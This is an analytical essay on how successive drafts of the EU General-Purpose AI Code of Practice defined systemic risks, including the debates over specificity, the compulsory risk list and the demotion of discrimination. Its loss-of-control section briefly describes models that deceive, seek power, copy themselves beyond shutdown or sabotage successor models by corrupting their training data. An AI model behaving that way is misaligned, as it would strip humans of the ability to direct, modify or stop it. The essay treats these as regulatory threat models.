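This condition can be read narrowly or broadly. The Act defines a systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On the narrow reading, a risk is "specific to" these capabilities only if it results from them, so that less advanced models do not pose it to a similar degree. A harm that an older model could cause just as easily would therefore not be systemic, however many people it affects.

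In their statement on the final text, the Chairs described specificity as the core of the definition and asked the Commission to issue enforcement priorities confirming that the obligations apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". The request suggests that the Commission had not yet clearly said so. Recital 111 gives some support to this narrow reading, since in the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

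Hacker and colleagues also read the Act narrowly, as tying systemic risk to the most advanced models, but they criticise it for doing so. They argue that large-scale discrimination and false output can destabilise institutions and yet may fall outside the definition. They add that finance researchers have long looked for systemic risk in the interactions between institutions as well as in the properties of each one.

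The fullest case for the broad reading is CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

1. A model with systemic risk has already passed a threshold that, under Recital 111, should be a strong predictor of capabilities and "associated systemic risk". A second test for each risk adds a condition that the Act does not need.
2. Under the Act, systemic risks increase with reach as well as with capabilities. An advanced model that thousands of applications rely on can amplify an old risk without creating a new one.
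3. Article 3(65) names fundamental rights, and Recital 110 names bias and privacy among its examples. The duty to report serious incidents also covers breaches of fundamental rights law.
4. Providers should therefore consider the scale of a model's impact and not only what is new about its capabilities.

The first premise is the weakest. In the European Commission's text of Recital 111, the passage concerns thresholds for classifying models. A threshold can predict that a model poses some systemic risk without showing which of its risks are systemic. If passing the threshold were enough to make a risk systemic, the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" would add nothing to the definition. The second premise is sound but compatible with the narrow reading, because a risk may have to be specific to advanced capabilities first and then also grow with reach. The third premise is stronger.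 Less advanced models can also be biased or leak personal data, so some of the examples in Recital 110 would seldom qualify as systemic risks on a strict narrow reading. Although a recital cannot override an article, it is a fair guide to what an unclear phrase in the article means.

Article 51 supports another argument for the broad reading, one that CDT does not use. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a page with the law as amended in July 2026, a model can be classified as having systemic risk because of its high-impact capabilities or because the Commission designates it. As quoted in the second draft, the article allows designation where a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the most advanced models. On the narrow reading, a model designated for its impact alone might have no systemic risks for its provider to assess, so designating it would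 serve little purpose. Hacker and colleagues would probably reply that the designation criteria are connected to the definition of systemic risk, which focuses on the most advanced models.

Appendix 1.2 can support both the narrow and the broad reading of "specific to". It lists "increases with model capabilities or may emerge at the frontier" as only a contributing characteristic of a risk. This favours the narrow reading, because if "specific to" meant no more than "increases with", the first essential characteristic would repeat a contributing one. But emergence at the frontier is also only contributing, so a risk can apparently be specific to high-impact capabilities without being new.

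An intermediate reading would treat a risk as specific to advanced capabilities if they make it materially worse than it would be with less capable models. The word "specific" would then still exclude some risks, but most of those listed in Recital 110 would qualify. Applying this reading would require comparing models, and there is no settled method for doing so. A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes to identify models with high-impact capabilities by reducing their results on many benchmarks to a simple overall measure. Such a measure can show that a model is among the most advanced, but not which of its risks result from its advanced capabilities.

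In the third draft, the Chairs also argued that some of the risks they had left off the compulsory list were serious but "better addressed" through other laws. CDT replied that those laws leave gaps. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems, not to the models inside them, and the Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Whether or not the gaps are as wide as CDT believes, Article 3(65) does not exclude risks covered by other laws. The Chairs' argument is a reason to keep a risk off the compulsory list, but it does not show that the risk is not systemic.

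CDT also claimed that discrimination passes even the narrow test. Two other cases show more clearly how the criteria work.

### Two hard cases

The first is AI-generated child sexual abuse material, on which the Chairs had asked for advice in November 2024. It fits several of the second draft's considerations because it violates fundamental rights, copies are almost impossible to withdraw once they circulate, and one person can produce a great deal of it. The obstacle to calling it systemic is specificity, since less advanced models can produce it too. The Chairs placed it among the additional risks for consideration, not on the compulsory list.

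The third draft made the obstacle harder to overcome. It names the material as an example of a risk to fundamental rights, but a signatory that read the new condition narrowly could set the risk aside no matter how badly its model performed on the other considerations. The final text has much the same result. It includes the material among the examples that signatories draw upon when they list possible risks. The material can spread across the value chain if many image tools use the same model, and it has at least two contributing characteristics, irreversibility and asymmetric impact. On the narrow reading, it still fails the first essential characteristic unless the signatory's model adds a capability that lesser models lack. On the middle reading, whether it meets that characteristic would depend on how much worse the advanced model makes the problem.

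Under the narrow reading, a risk could also, oddly, stop counting as systemic as it grows. Suppose a leading model is the first to generate long, convincing video. Abusive videos of that quality are then a risk specific to the most advanced models. Once cheaper models can make them too, the risk has grown but is no longer specific to the most advanced models, so their providers could stop treating it as systemic.

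The second case is a failure of many services at once because they all rely on one model. For example, a faulty update could make a popular model give wrong answers after hospitals, banks and public offices have all built it into their software. The second draft lists this risk among the additional risks, as "single points of failures". Such a failure is fast, cascades and begins with a single event, though engineers could probably reverse the fault itself within days. It meets the practical considerations less well, because a provider can test its updates but may not know which hospitals depend on the model or whether they have a backup.

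The Chairs removed that difficulty in the third draft by dropping the practical considerations. They also dropped the phrase about single points of failure, leaving broader entries on critical infrastructure and financial stability. In the final text, the risk from many services depending on one model fits the essential characteristic on the value chain almost perfectly, and it is also cascading and reach-dependent. The problem is again whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, since a mediocre model could cause the same failure if enough services used it. A signatory might answer that so many services chose the model because it was the most capable. But the danger comes from their dependence on it, and would remain if a better model appeared the next day.

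Hacker and colleagues treat the failure of one widely adopted model as the first of four levels of systemic risk from AI. Such a failure is also close to systemic risk in finance, which is the breakdown of a whole system rather than of its individual parts. The Code's first essential characteristic, read narrowly, would exclude this kind of failure.

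## The risks every signatory must assess

The Chairs applied the criteria to a few risks themselves and wrote the result into the Code. These risks form the compulsory list, which shrank from six entries in the first draft to five in the second and four in the third. The final text keeps the same four: CBRN risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The second draft no longer listed automated AI research separately, and the third removed discrimination.

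In every round, the Chairs also reworded the entries they kept, sometimes by only a word or two. The table quotes the key phrases from the European Commission's first draft, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and the final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. "GPAISR" is the drafters' abbreviation for a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk.

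| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What signatories do | "will treat the following as systemic risks" | "commit to treating the following as systemic risks" | "shall select for further assessment and, where necessary, mitigation" | "will identify" the "specified systemic risks" |
| Cyber offence | "offensive cyber capabilities such as vulnerability discovery or exploitation" | "could enable large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" | As in the second draft, with "operational use" among the examples | "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks"; "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" |
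| CBRN | "Dual-use science risks" enabling "weapons attacks" | "weapons attacks"; "significantly lowering the barriers of entry" | "attacks or accidents"; "increasing the potential impact achieved" | "attacks or accidents"; "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved"; "related weapons or materials" |
| Manipulation | "large-scale persuasion and manipulation"; "disinformation or misinformation"; "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge" | "large-scale manipulation with risks to fundamental rights or democratic values" | "targeted distortion of the behaviour of persons"; "significant harm on a large scale" | "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs"; "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" |
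| Loss of control | "inability to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI models" | Renamed "Loss of human oversight": "inability to oversee and control" | "Loss of control" again: "large-scale safety or security threats" | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
| Automated AI research | Own entry: "could greatly increase the pace of AI development" | Under loss of human oversight: "could greatly accelerate AI research and development" | Under loss of control: "unpredictable emergence of GPAISRs without adequate risk mitigations" | Under loss of control: "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" |
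| Discrimination | "Large-scale illegal discrimination" | "causing large-scale illegal discrimination" | Not on the list | Not on the list |

The order of the risks also changed. Cyber offence came first in all three drafts. In the final text, CBRN risks come first and loss of control, which was last in the third draft, comes second. The Chairs did not explain whether the order has any meaning, a point that CDT Europe had raised about the first draft.

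### Cyberattacks and weapons

The first draft's entry on cyber offence had no threshold of its own, but in the second draft the Chairs restricted the entry to "large-scale sophisticated" attacks. The new wording would cover a model that finds flaws in a power grid's software and writes the code to exploit them, but not one that helps a teenager break into a single badly protected website.

The Chairs did not define "large-scale", but a sample definition in the third draft gives some idea of the most serious cyber risks. It treats cyber risk as unacceptable if a model can completely automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. The Chairs offered the sample only to show how such a definition could be structured, and did not endorse its content. Signatories must also assess a risk well before it becomes unacceptable, so the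 sample is a poor guide to how serious a cyber risk must be for the entry on cyber offence to cover it.

In the final text, the Chairs added a sentence naming two ways a model can contribute to cyberattacks: by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or by significantly increasing the impact they achieve. The first mainly concerns people who could not carry out an attack before, and the second mainly concerns those who already could. The addition makes some cases harder to classify, such as a model that lets thousands of unskilled criminals each hold a small firm's files to ransom. Together the attacks do large-scale damage, but none of them is sophisticated. The added sentence suggests that they count, because the model has lowered the barriers, but the word "sophisticated" suggests that they do not.

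The entry on CBRN risks became more specific but also broader. The Chairs dropped the phrase "dual-use science", which could describe much ordinary chemistry and biology, and introduced the language about barriers in the second draft. The third draft added accidents, so the entry now covers a researcher who follows a model's faulty advice and releases a pathogen by mistake. The final text adds "materials", which would include a dangerous substance not yet made into a weapon.

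The second draft also had a note protecting legitimate research. The third draft removed it from the entry, but a recital in the final text encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

"Large-scale" and "significantly lowering" have different effects. "Large-scale sophisticated" is part of the definition of cyber offence, so it excludes smaller attacks. "Significantly lowering" the barriers to CBRN weapons follows "This includes", and under the third draft's glossary, "including" introduces a minimum set that is not exhaustive. A model that lowers the barriers only slightly is therefore not automatically outside the entry on CBRN risks. Its provider would have to argue from the Act's definition that the effect is too small to matter.

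The entry also gives no baseline for "significantly". The evaluation methods in the final text include human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without a model's help. The results depend heavily on what the comparison group may use. A model might help novices far more than a web search does, but hardly more than models that anyone can already download.

### From misinformation to targeted manipulation

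The first draft's entry on persuasion and manipulation covered several harms that can occur without anyone manipulating people. For example, misinformation can spread when people repeat a model's mistakes, and knowledge can become more uniform when millions of people ask the same model the same question and get similar answers. In the second draft, the Chairs removed both of these harms and kept large-scale, harmful manipulation. They also took "persuasion" out of the entry's title and treated it as a capability that manipulation might draw on, which makes sense because persuasion can be harmless, as when a doctor persuades a patient to stop smoking.

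The third draft brought the entry closer to the AI Act's ban on manipulative AI systems by requiring that a person take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way likely to cause significant harm on a large scale. Fraud, which the Chairs gave as an example, fits this requirement because a victim who transfers money has made an identifiable decision. Political propaganda fits less well because it may change what people believe about an opponent or an election without leading to any one decision that an evaluator could trace to the model. The third draft's entry no longer mentioned elections.

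The Chairs had also included a rule of thumb that worked in the opposite direction. Under it, a risk of harmful manipulation existed if the provider could not rule out, beyond reasonable doubt, that its model would enable an AI system to use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. Few providers could have ruled this out, because almost any capable chatbot can write a deceptive message when told to. Signatories had to assess manipulation anyway, so the rule would mainly have affected what they could conclude.

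In the final text, the Chairs dropped this rule and the requirement that a decision be changed. The entry now covers distorting people's beliefs as well as their behaviour, and it mentions democratic processes. The risk can be large in scale because of the number of people targeted or the importance of a single target, so a model that deceives one central banker in a long conversation could qualify. Large-scale fraud is no longer a named example but probably still counts as deception of a large population. Misinformation without a manipulator did not return to the compulsory list, although "false content" is among the examples that signatories use when looking for other risks.

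### Loss of control and automated AI research

In the second draft, the Chairs renamed "loss of control" to "loss of human oversight" and connected it to threats to public safety and to other systemic risks. They restored the old name in the third draft after stakeholders said it was clearer. The restored name is the only change to these four entries that the Chairs specifically attributed to feedback, though the European Commission credited feedback with the third draft's improvements in general.

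The two names describe different failures. Oversight involves watching and understanding what a model does, while control also requires being able to stop it. An engineer who approves a model's actions without reading them has lost oversight but can still switch the model off. Engineers could also see exactly what a model is doing but be unable to stop it because it has copied itself to other computers.

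The final text defines loss of control more practically, by whether humans can reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An evaluator can at least begin to test each of these, for example by ordering a model to stop mid-task and checking whether it does. The Chairs also removed the reference to large-scale threats, so the definition no longer describes the resulting harm. Read literally, the new wording might cover any model whose provider publishes its parameters, the numbers that make the model work, since nobody can then shut down every copy. The Chairs probably did not intend this. The listed causes, such as deception and power-seeking, concern the model's behaviour, and signatories are to read the list in light of the Act's definition when in doubt.

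Automated AI research has been part of this entry since the second draft. In the first draft, the concern was partly the speed of AI development itself. In the third, it was the unpredictable emergence of advanced models without adequate safeguards. The final text treats automated research as one of several ways in which humans might lose control, which affects what a signatory must assess. If a company used its model to do most of its AI research while staff approved each step, progress might become much faster than regulators or other companies could follow. The compulsory list does not clearly cover that acceleration as long as the staff can direct and stop the model.

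There is a reasonable case for extending the entry to cover such acceleration, since a faster pace leaves less time to test each new model. The case against it is that speed is not a harm in itself, as Hugging Face had argued about the first draft. The final text partly fills the gap by requiring signatories to describe to the AI Office how they use a model, including to develop, oversee and evaluate other models.

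### Whether a signatory could set a listed risk aside

In the first draft, a signatory could argue that a listed risk was not "particularly relevant" to its model. The second draft mostly removed this option by committing signatories both to treat the listed risks as systemic and to include them in risk identification. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* found it unclear how "commit to treating", used for the compulsory risks, would differ from "commit to considering", used for the others. The provision on risk identification partly clarifies this, since it required signatories to include the compulsory risks but only invited them to draw from the others.

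In the third draft, the Chairs wrote that signatories "shall select" the "selected types" of systemic risk, which the Chairs had already chosen. This duty is unconditional, whereas the next sentence requires signatories to select other risks only where they can reasonably foresee them. Reading an exception into the general commitment, which refers to risks "significant enough to warrant further assessment", would make the more specific, unconditional duty pointless.

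The final text is the clearest in requiring signatories to identify both the risks they find through the selection process and the four specified systemic risks. A signatory therefore cannot leave out one of the four because it considers the risk remote or doubts that it meets the Act's definition.

A signatory can, however, assess a remote risk with little effort. Under the final text, a provider whose model has learned almost no chemistry or biology must still write a scenario for CBRN risks, test the model and define at least one risk tier that the model has not reached. But a recital allows it to use less advanced methods if they conclusively rule out the risk. The provider might finish the assessment within days, though it would still have to produce evidence. The third draft similarly made more sophisticated model evaluations unnecessary if a simple but rigorous test showed beyond reasonable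 doubt that the model could not pose a given level of risk.

### Objections to the four risks

Hugging Face published its objections to the third draft in March 2025, two days after the draft came out. It first criticised the decision to "enshrine two of the most problematic categories" of systemic risk but did not name them. It then objected to CBRN risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, three of the four risks every signatory had to assess. The two unnamed categories were most likely manipulation and loss of control, because it disputed the Chairs' definition of manipulation and the plausibility of loss of control as described. On CBRN risks, it argued only that the evidence did not yet justify a compulsory assessment. It accepted cyber offence as "by far the most concrete" of the four and thought collaboration could reduce the cost of testing for it.

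On CBRN risks, Hugging Face quoted a study of biological risks that found that current language models and biological design tools posed no immediate danger, and that researchers needed better ways to understand future models. The second finding weakens the objection, because regular assessment is a way to find out how the risk will develop. An unlikely attack can also deserve attention if it would have very many victims.

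The company saw no convincing evidence that the performance of advanced models played a major role in misinformation on online platforms. It also complained that developers would define "harmful" and "manipulation" themselves, although their commercial interests might conflict with public health. The first objection had some force against the broad manipulation entry of November 2024, but less against later versions that focus on targeting and long conversations. The second is a good argument for a tighter definition, though the third draft had already limited signatories' discretion by referring them to the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices. If commercial interests distort a developer's judgement, making the assessment optional would give that developer more discretion.

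Hugging Face described loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario than to a hazard". It also noted that the studies the drafters cited came mainly from companies whose success depended on how capable their models appeared, and that outsiders knew too little about the tested systems. This criticism of the evidence is fair and is a reason to have independent evaluators test the models, which the final text generally requires. Hugging Face's view that the risk was implausible concerned the models of early 2025 and needs checking against each new generation. The third draft gave a fairly concrete example of an unacceptable level of the risk, in which a model sabotages its successors by corrupting their training data and hiding weaknesses in their code.

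Hugging Face's most persuasive argument was that a developer cannot show it has been properly diligent without a scientific consensus on how to assess these risks. A large company can publish results that are loosely connected to the risk, it argued, but a small team that relies on open, collaborative research cannot. Hugging Face expected more small teams to reach the state of the art, so the Chairs' assumption that the rules would apply to only a few companies did not reassure it. It proposed moving the three risks to the optional list at least until the first review, two years later.

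The Chairs kept all four risks on the compulsory list in the final text but reduced some of the work. For example, a signatory does not need independent external evaluators if its model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment and the signatory has enough information about that other model. Smaller companies can also submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for support. Every signatory must still define measurable tiers for manipulation and loss of control, although there is no scientific consensus on how to measure either.

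Others thought the list was too short. ALLAI had said that even the six risks in the first draft were too few. None of the risks it asked to add became a separate compulsory risk, although one of them, people's loss of control over their own choices, is close to the entry on manipulation. The best argument for leaving out the rest is that many of them, such as unfair competition or displacement of workers, depend more on how companies use AI than on capabilities that only the most advanced models have.

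### Whether to have a compulsory list at all

A compulsory list sets the minimum that every signatory must assess. Without one, signatories could choose to assess few risks, and they would make that choice before testing their models. With the list, no signatory can gain an advantage over its competitors by ignoring cyber offence, and the AI Office does not have to argue with each company about whether to cover it.

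The list also makes it easier to share work, because signatories that all test for the same four risks can pool evaluation methods, and outside evaluators can specialise. Companies seem to have begun organising their own policies around the list. One developer's *Safety & Security Framework* (2025), from the month after the final text, lists the same four risks as its "primary risk categories" and provides for any other systemic risks specific to a model's capabilities.

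In the second draft, the Chairs wanted signatories to define their risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale" where possible. They dropped this in the third draft because it contradicted signatories' freedom to define tiers in different ways. Two signatories may therefore both report an acceptable cyber risk, one because its model cannot attack a bank without human help and the other because its model cannot take down a power grid. The AI Office can see that both assessed the risk and can examine their evidence, but it cannot rank the two models from their tiers alone.

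The list will also become outdated. In the third draft, the Chairs recommended a full review every two years, with a faster procedure for emergency updates to prevent imminent, large-scale and irreversible harm. Hugging Face welcomed regular reviews because they would let companies focus on immediate risks instead of predicting how the technology would develop years ahead. But a review cannot by itself add a fifth risk for every signatory because, according to the third draft's preamble, signatories must sign an update before it binds them. By then, the models that pose the new risk may already be on the market. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's final text, the Chairs were still asking the Commission to present an updating mechanism. These delays are a reason to list a severe risk before the evidence is complete, but they also mean that an entry that proves unnecessary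 will take time to remove.

Civil society critics were more concerned about risks outside the list. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* traces the two tiers of risk back to the first draft and argues that the Code came to dramatically limit how far developers must mitigate human rights risks. In a joint letter on the third draft, published by CDT (2025), civil society organisations warned that external evaluators would examine only the risks the provider had identified. They added that a provider could refuse to share information about an optional risk with companies building on its model because it had never selected that risk.

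The signatories' letter is better read as an argument for a longer list, or for a stricter duty to look for risks beyond it, than as an objection to having a list. If the Chairs had abolished the compulsory list, providers would have chosen which risks to assess, and external evaluators might have had even less to examine.

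## The optional risks and the dispute over discrimination

Each version of the Code also names risks outside the compulsory list. Privacy was among them from the start, and the Chairs moved discrimination there from the compulsory list in March 2025. Critics said that the Code had made fundamental rights voluntary. Whether they were right depends on which steps a signatory could skip (considering a risk, assessing it, or reporting on it to the AI Office), and these changed with every version.

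### What was optional in each text

In the first draft, signatories "may identify" systemic risks beyond the six listed types. The Chairs gave examples, including large-scale invasions of privacy and risks to public health, but a signatory could ignore them all, and the rules on risk identification did not require it to explain why.

The Chairs gave these risks their own section, 3.3, in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The section covers unreliable infrastructure and systems, fundamental rights such as privacy, and any other risk with large-scale negative effects on, for example, public health or democratic processes. The draft contradicts itself on whether signatories must consider these risks. Under Section 3.3, they "commit to considering" them when they identify additional systemic risks "as outlined in Commitment 7", but under Commitment 7 they are only "invited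 to draw from" Section 3.3.

Reading Section 3.3 as conditional does not quite reconcile the two provisions. On that reading, a signatory must consider the listed risks only if it chooses to look for additional ones, but Commitment 7 also commits signatories to using the Chairs' criteria as a basis for including additional risks, which implies that they must look. The stricter reading, that signatories must always consider the listed risks, also fits the recital on effective risk assessment better. But even on that reading, signatories only had to consider the risks. A signatory could briefly consider privacy and decide that its model posed no systemic risk of that kind, and neither provision required it to record its reasons.

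In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the list became Appendix 1.2, which named further types of risk "for potential consideration" when signatories selected systemic risks. Signatories were to consider the list "as appropriate". However, if they could reasonably foresee that a model would pose another systemic risk, and that risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, under the draft they "shall additionally select" it for assessment. The Chairs' summary of changes obscured this conditional requirement by describing the listed risks as ones that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". The summary was not part of the rules, but readers would naturally look there for the Chairs' intentions.

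According to the same summary, the third draft also introduced a requirement that signatories document their selection of risks in the Model Report, which they submit to the AI Office for each model.

The final text, as published by the Future of Life Institute, no longer has a separate optional list. Appendix 1.1 gives five broad types of risk taken from Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Every signatory must compile its own list of risks from these types, and it "will draw upon" a set of examples that includes non-discrimination and privacy. It must use the examples, but the wording does not clearly require it to list them all. The signatory then decides which of the listed risks are systemic and assesses only those. It must describe in its Model Report how it identified them.

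| | Considering the risk | Assessing the risk | Reporting to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Optional | Only if the signatory chose to identify the risk | No duty to explain omissions in the identification rules |
| Second draft | Compulsory under Section 3.3, optional under Commitment 7 | Only if the signatory included the risk | No duty to explain omissions in either provision |
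| Third draft | "As appropriate" | Compulsory if the risk was foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | Compulsory for the selection of risks |
| Final text | Compulsory | Compulsory if the signatory identifies the risk as systemic | Compulsory for the identification process |

The contents of the list changed less than its status. The third draft dropped "surveillance" and "human agency" and added freedom of expression and hateful or false content. The final text added public mental health and the concentration of power.

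### Discrimination and privacy in the four texts

Large-scale illegal discrimination was the last of the six compulsory risks in the first draft. CDT Europe asked for a broader entry, citing evidence of serious and perhaps intractable bias in existing models, the many kinds of decisions in which people were likely to use them, and the fundamental nature of the right to non-discrimination.

The Chairs nevertheless kept the words "large-scale" and "illegal" in the second draft, and they gave two examples of the risk. In one, organisations widely use models for high-stakes automated decisions that discriminate against large numbers of people. In the other, a model passes its discriminatory patterns on to many applications built on it. They also added notes to exclude lawful expression and intentional misuse. The entry would therefore cover a model that marked women down unprompted in thousands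 of companies, but not an employer who told a model to reject women.

Adding a risk to the compulsory list would have created considerable work for signatories, who also had to define an unacceptable level of each risk on it. For discrimination, a signatory might have set a maximum gap between the rates at which its model recommends equally qualified applicants from two ethnic groups. No company had to do this under the Code, because the text that companies signed no longer included the entry on discrimination.

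The second draft's definition may have made the entry easier to remove. It attributed the risk to "model propensities", meaning things a model tends to do, while the entry on cyber offence started from a model's capabilities. Article 3(65) of the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities. But this cannot fully explain the removal, because the third draft's entries on manipulation and loss of control also mention propensities.

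The third draft listed "risk to non-discrimination" as one of several examples of risks to fundamental rights in Appendix 1.2, and dropped the qualifiers "large-scale" and "illegal". CDT Europe had asked for those qualifiers to be removed, but from a compulsory entry. The final text lists "non-discrimination" among the examples in Appendix 1.1.

The Chairs never added privacy to the compulsory list, although CDT Europe had asked them to and Recital 110 of the Act names it alongside discrimination. They evidently did not think that a mention in the recital was enough reason to include it.

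| | Discrimination | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Compulsory | Example of a further risk that signatories may identify |
| Second draft | Compulsory: "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" | Additional risk: "privacy infringements and surveillance" |
| Third draft | For potential consideration: "risk to non-discrimination" | For potential consideration: "risk to privacy and the protection of personal data" |
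| Final text | Example for the signatory's own list: "non-discrimination" | Example for the signatory's own list: "privacy and the protection of personal data" |

The final text also mentions discrimination elsewhere. It lists "discriminatory bias" as a source of risk, so signatories consider it when they analyse the risks on their own lists. The compulsory entry on harmful manipulation mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or religion. This would cover a campaign that targets members of a religious minority to deceive them, but not a tool that rejects their loan applications.

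### The Chairs' reasons

In the third draft, the Chairs briefly explained that they had "sharpened" the compulsory list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and that some serious risks were "better addressed" by other laws. They did not name discrimination, but it was the only risk they had removed from the list since the second draft, so the explanation must have included it.

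They also wrote that keeping the list of other risks open avoided "locking in an inappropriately small set of systemic risks" at a time of high uncertainty. That is a good reason to have an open list beside the compulsory one, but it does not explain why discrimination should move from the compulsory list to the open one.

The Chairs gave another reason in an online explainer, quoted in *Civil society’s urgent warning*, a joint letter to the Commission from late March 2025. They said the aim was to "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" by using a kind of safety framework that many companies already had. This argument is practical and has no bearing on whether discrimination meets the Act's definition.

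### Is discrimination specific to the most capable models?

The argument that discrimination is not "specific to" advanced capabilities is that less capable models can cause it too. Suppose an employer could use either a small, outdated model or one of the most advanced to rank job applications. Both learned from text that associates certain names with certain jobs, so both may treat applicants unfairly, and the older model may well be worse. The small model could not, however, carry out a sophisticated cyberattack. If "specific to" means that the risk must result from advanced capabilities, discrimination seems not to qualify.

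Critics replied by citing the Act. Article 3(65) refers to negative effects on fundamental rights, and Recital 110 refers to "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies". Article 3(65) does not settle the matter, because it mentions fundamental rights only in describing the effects of a systemic risk, and the same sentence requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Recital 110 is better evidence, because the legislators chose discrimination as an example of a possible systemic risk. A reading under which discrimination is almost never a systemic risk therefore needs a good explanation.

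The recital implies only that a provider should not dismiss discrimination without examining its own model. It does not show that discrimination belongs on a compulsory list. The Act does not provide for such a list, and the recital also mentions major accidents, which the Chairs never made a separate compulsory entry.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) also argued that the evidence shows discrimination passes the test. It cited research on African-American English, a dialect associated with descendants of enslaved people in the United States. The researchers found that larger models could be more prejudiced against speakers of the dialect despite understanding it better. If this holds more generally, some forms of bias get worse as models improve, and the comparison with the outdated model is misleading.

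The finding is limited to one kind of prejudice in one language, and the models tested predate those that the final text covers. It shows that the bias can increase with scale, but not that smaller models lack it. That would not satisfy the strictest reading of "specific to". It might satisfy a reading that includes risks that advanced models make materially worse, at least for biases that follow this pattern. A provider could check for the pattern by testing its own model against smaller ones.

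### Whether other laws cover the gap

The other laws the Chairs referred to may not address all discrimination. For example, a company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model must manage risks to fundamental rights if the tool counts as high-risk under the AI Act. But as CDT pointed out, that duty covers only risks the company can reasonably reduce through the design of its tool or through technical information. If the bias comes from the underlying model, redesigning the tool may not remove it.

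The company may not know about the bias either. The third draft required model providers to document the measures they took to detect identifiable biases, but did not require them to share that documentation with companies building on their models. CDT also argued that the Act's rules on examining data for bias would have little effect here unless the same company had developed both the tool and the model.

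CDT perhaps understates what such a company can do. Even without the training data, the company can submit matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name, compare the results and switch to another model if it finds a large gap. But thousands of companies would have to repeat tests that the model provider could run once, and many would lack the expertise. Some products built on the model would also fall outside the high-risk rules.

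The other laws that the Chairs named help even less with discrimination. The Digital Services Act does not require a model provider to assess risks unless it runs a very large platform or search engine, and according to CDT the Digital Markets Act does not require any assessment of risks to fundamental rights. The General Data Protection Regulation is more relevant to privacy, but CDT noted that Europe's data protection authorities decide case by case whether a model contains personal data, and that their opinion leaves providers to judge which safeguards to use. The Chairs reasonably argued that discrimination depends partly on how a product uses a model, but they did not show that existing law deals with discrimination that comes from the model itself.

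The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, compared general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of certifying every vehicle built with them. The analogy fits a bias that the model carries into every application, but it fits less well when the harm depends on the application. The same model may do no damage in a poetry generator but a great deal in a tool that screens tenants.

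### The protests of March 2025

CDT published its analysis on 18 March, a week after the third draft. Besides its legal arguments, it pointed out that signatories had to define an unacceptable level for each compulsory risk, which meant deciding in advance when they would withhold a model. They had no such duty for risks in Appendix 1.2 that they did not select. CDT concluded that the draft actively discouraged providers from assessing risks to fundamental rights, because it told them to select such risks only if they were specific to high-impact capabilities.

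CDT also thought the draft was inconsistent with the rest of the Act, which lets the Commission write its own specifications if technical standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. It found it strange that this failing would justify rejecting a standard but be acceptable in the Code. CDT wrongly said that the draft omitted environmental risk altogether, but Appendix 1.2 lists "risk to the environment".

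The protest with the most political weight came on 25 March, when eight of the AI Act's negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. They included Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states as a Spanish minister. *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) includes the full letter. The signatories expressed "great concern" that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", and said that this "was never the intention" of the agreement between Parliament and the member states.

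For example, they warned that if the providers of the most influential models adopted extreme political positions or made their models less reliable, those providers could contribute to discrimination, assist foreign interference or restrict people's access to information. They said the damage to Europe's economy and democracy could be severe as more businesses came to depend on the models.

The signatories' main legal argument was that the Chairs had confused which models the rules cover with which risks the providers of those models must assess. Capabilities are one way to decide whether a model is covered. Once it is, they argued, its provider must assess every systemic risk it may pose, including risks to fundamental rights. They compared this to the Digital Services Act, under which the largest platforms must assess systemic risks once the Commission has designated them.

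The letter's argument overlooks part of the Act's definition of systemic risk. It quotes the part about fundamental rights but does not address the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which appear in the definition as well as in the logic for classifying models. The negotiators' later statements about what they intended are also weaker evidence than the text they adopted, although it matters that negotiators from four political groups agreed on the point.

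The signatories also cited case law of the EU's Court of Justice under which only the legislature may adopt the essential rules on a subject, and argued that a code of practice cannot narrow the Act. That is correct, but the third draft did not formally narrow the Act, since its preamble left providers responsible for systemic risks that the Code did not cover. The more realistic danger was that providers would treat the Code as complete and that the Commission would accept this by approving the Code.

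The phrase "entirely voluntary" exaggerated the rules in the third draft, though it fairly described the Chairs' summary. The Chairs had separated compulsory from additional risks in the second draft. The third draft was the first to place discrimination on the lower level, and it set a stricter condition for moving a risk back up. Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the news service MLex, wrote that the signatories also objected to the hierarchy of systemic risks, but described it as introduced in the third draft.

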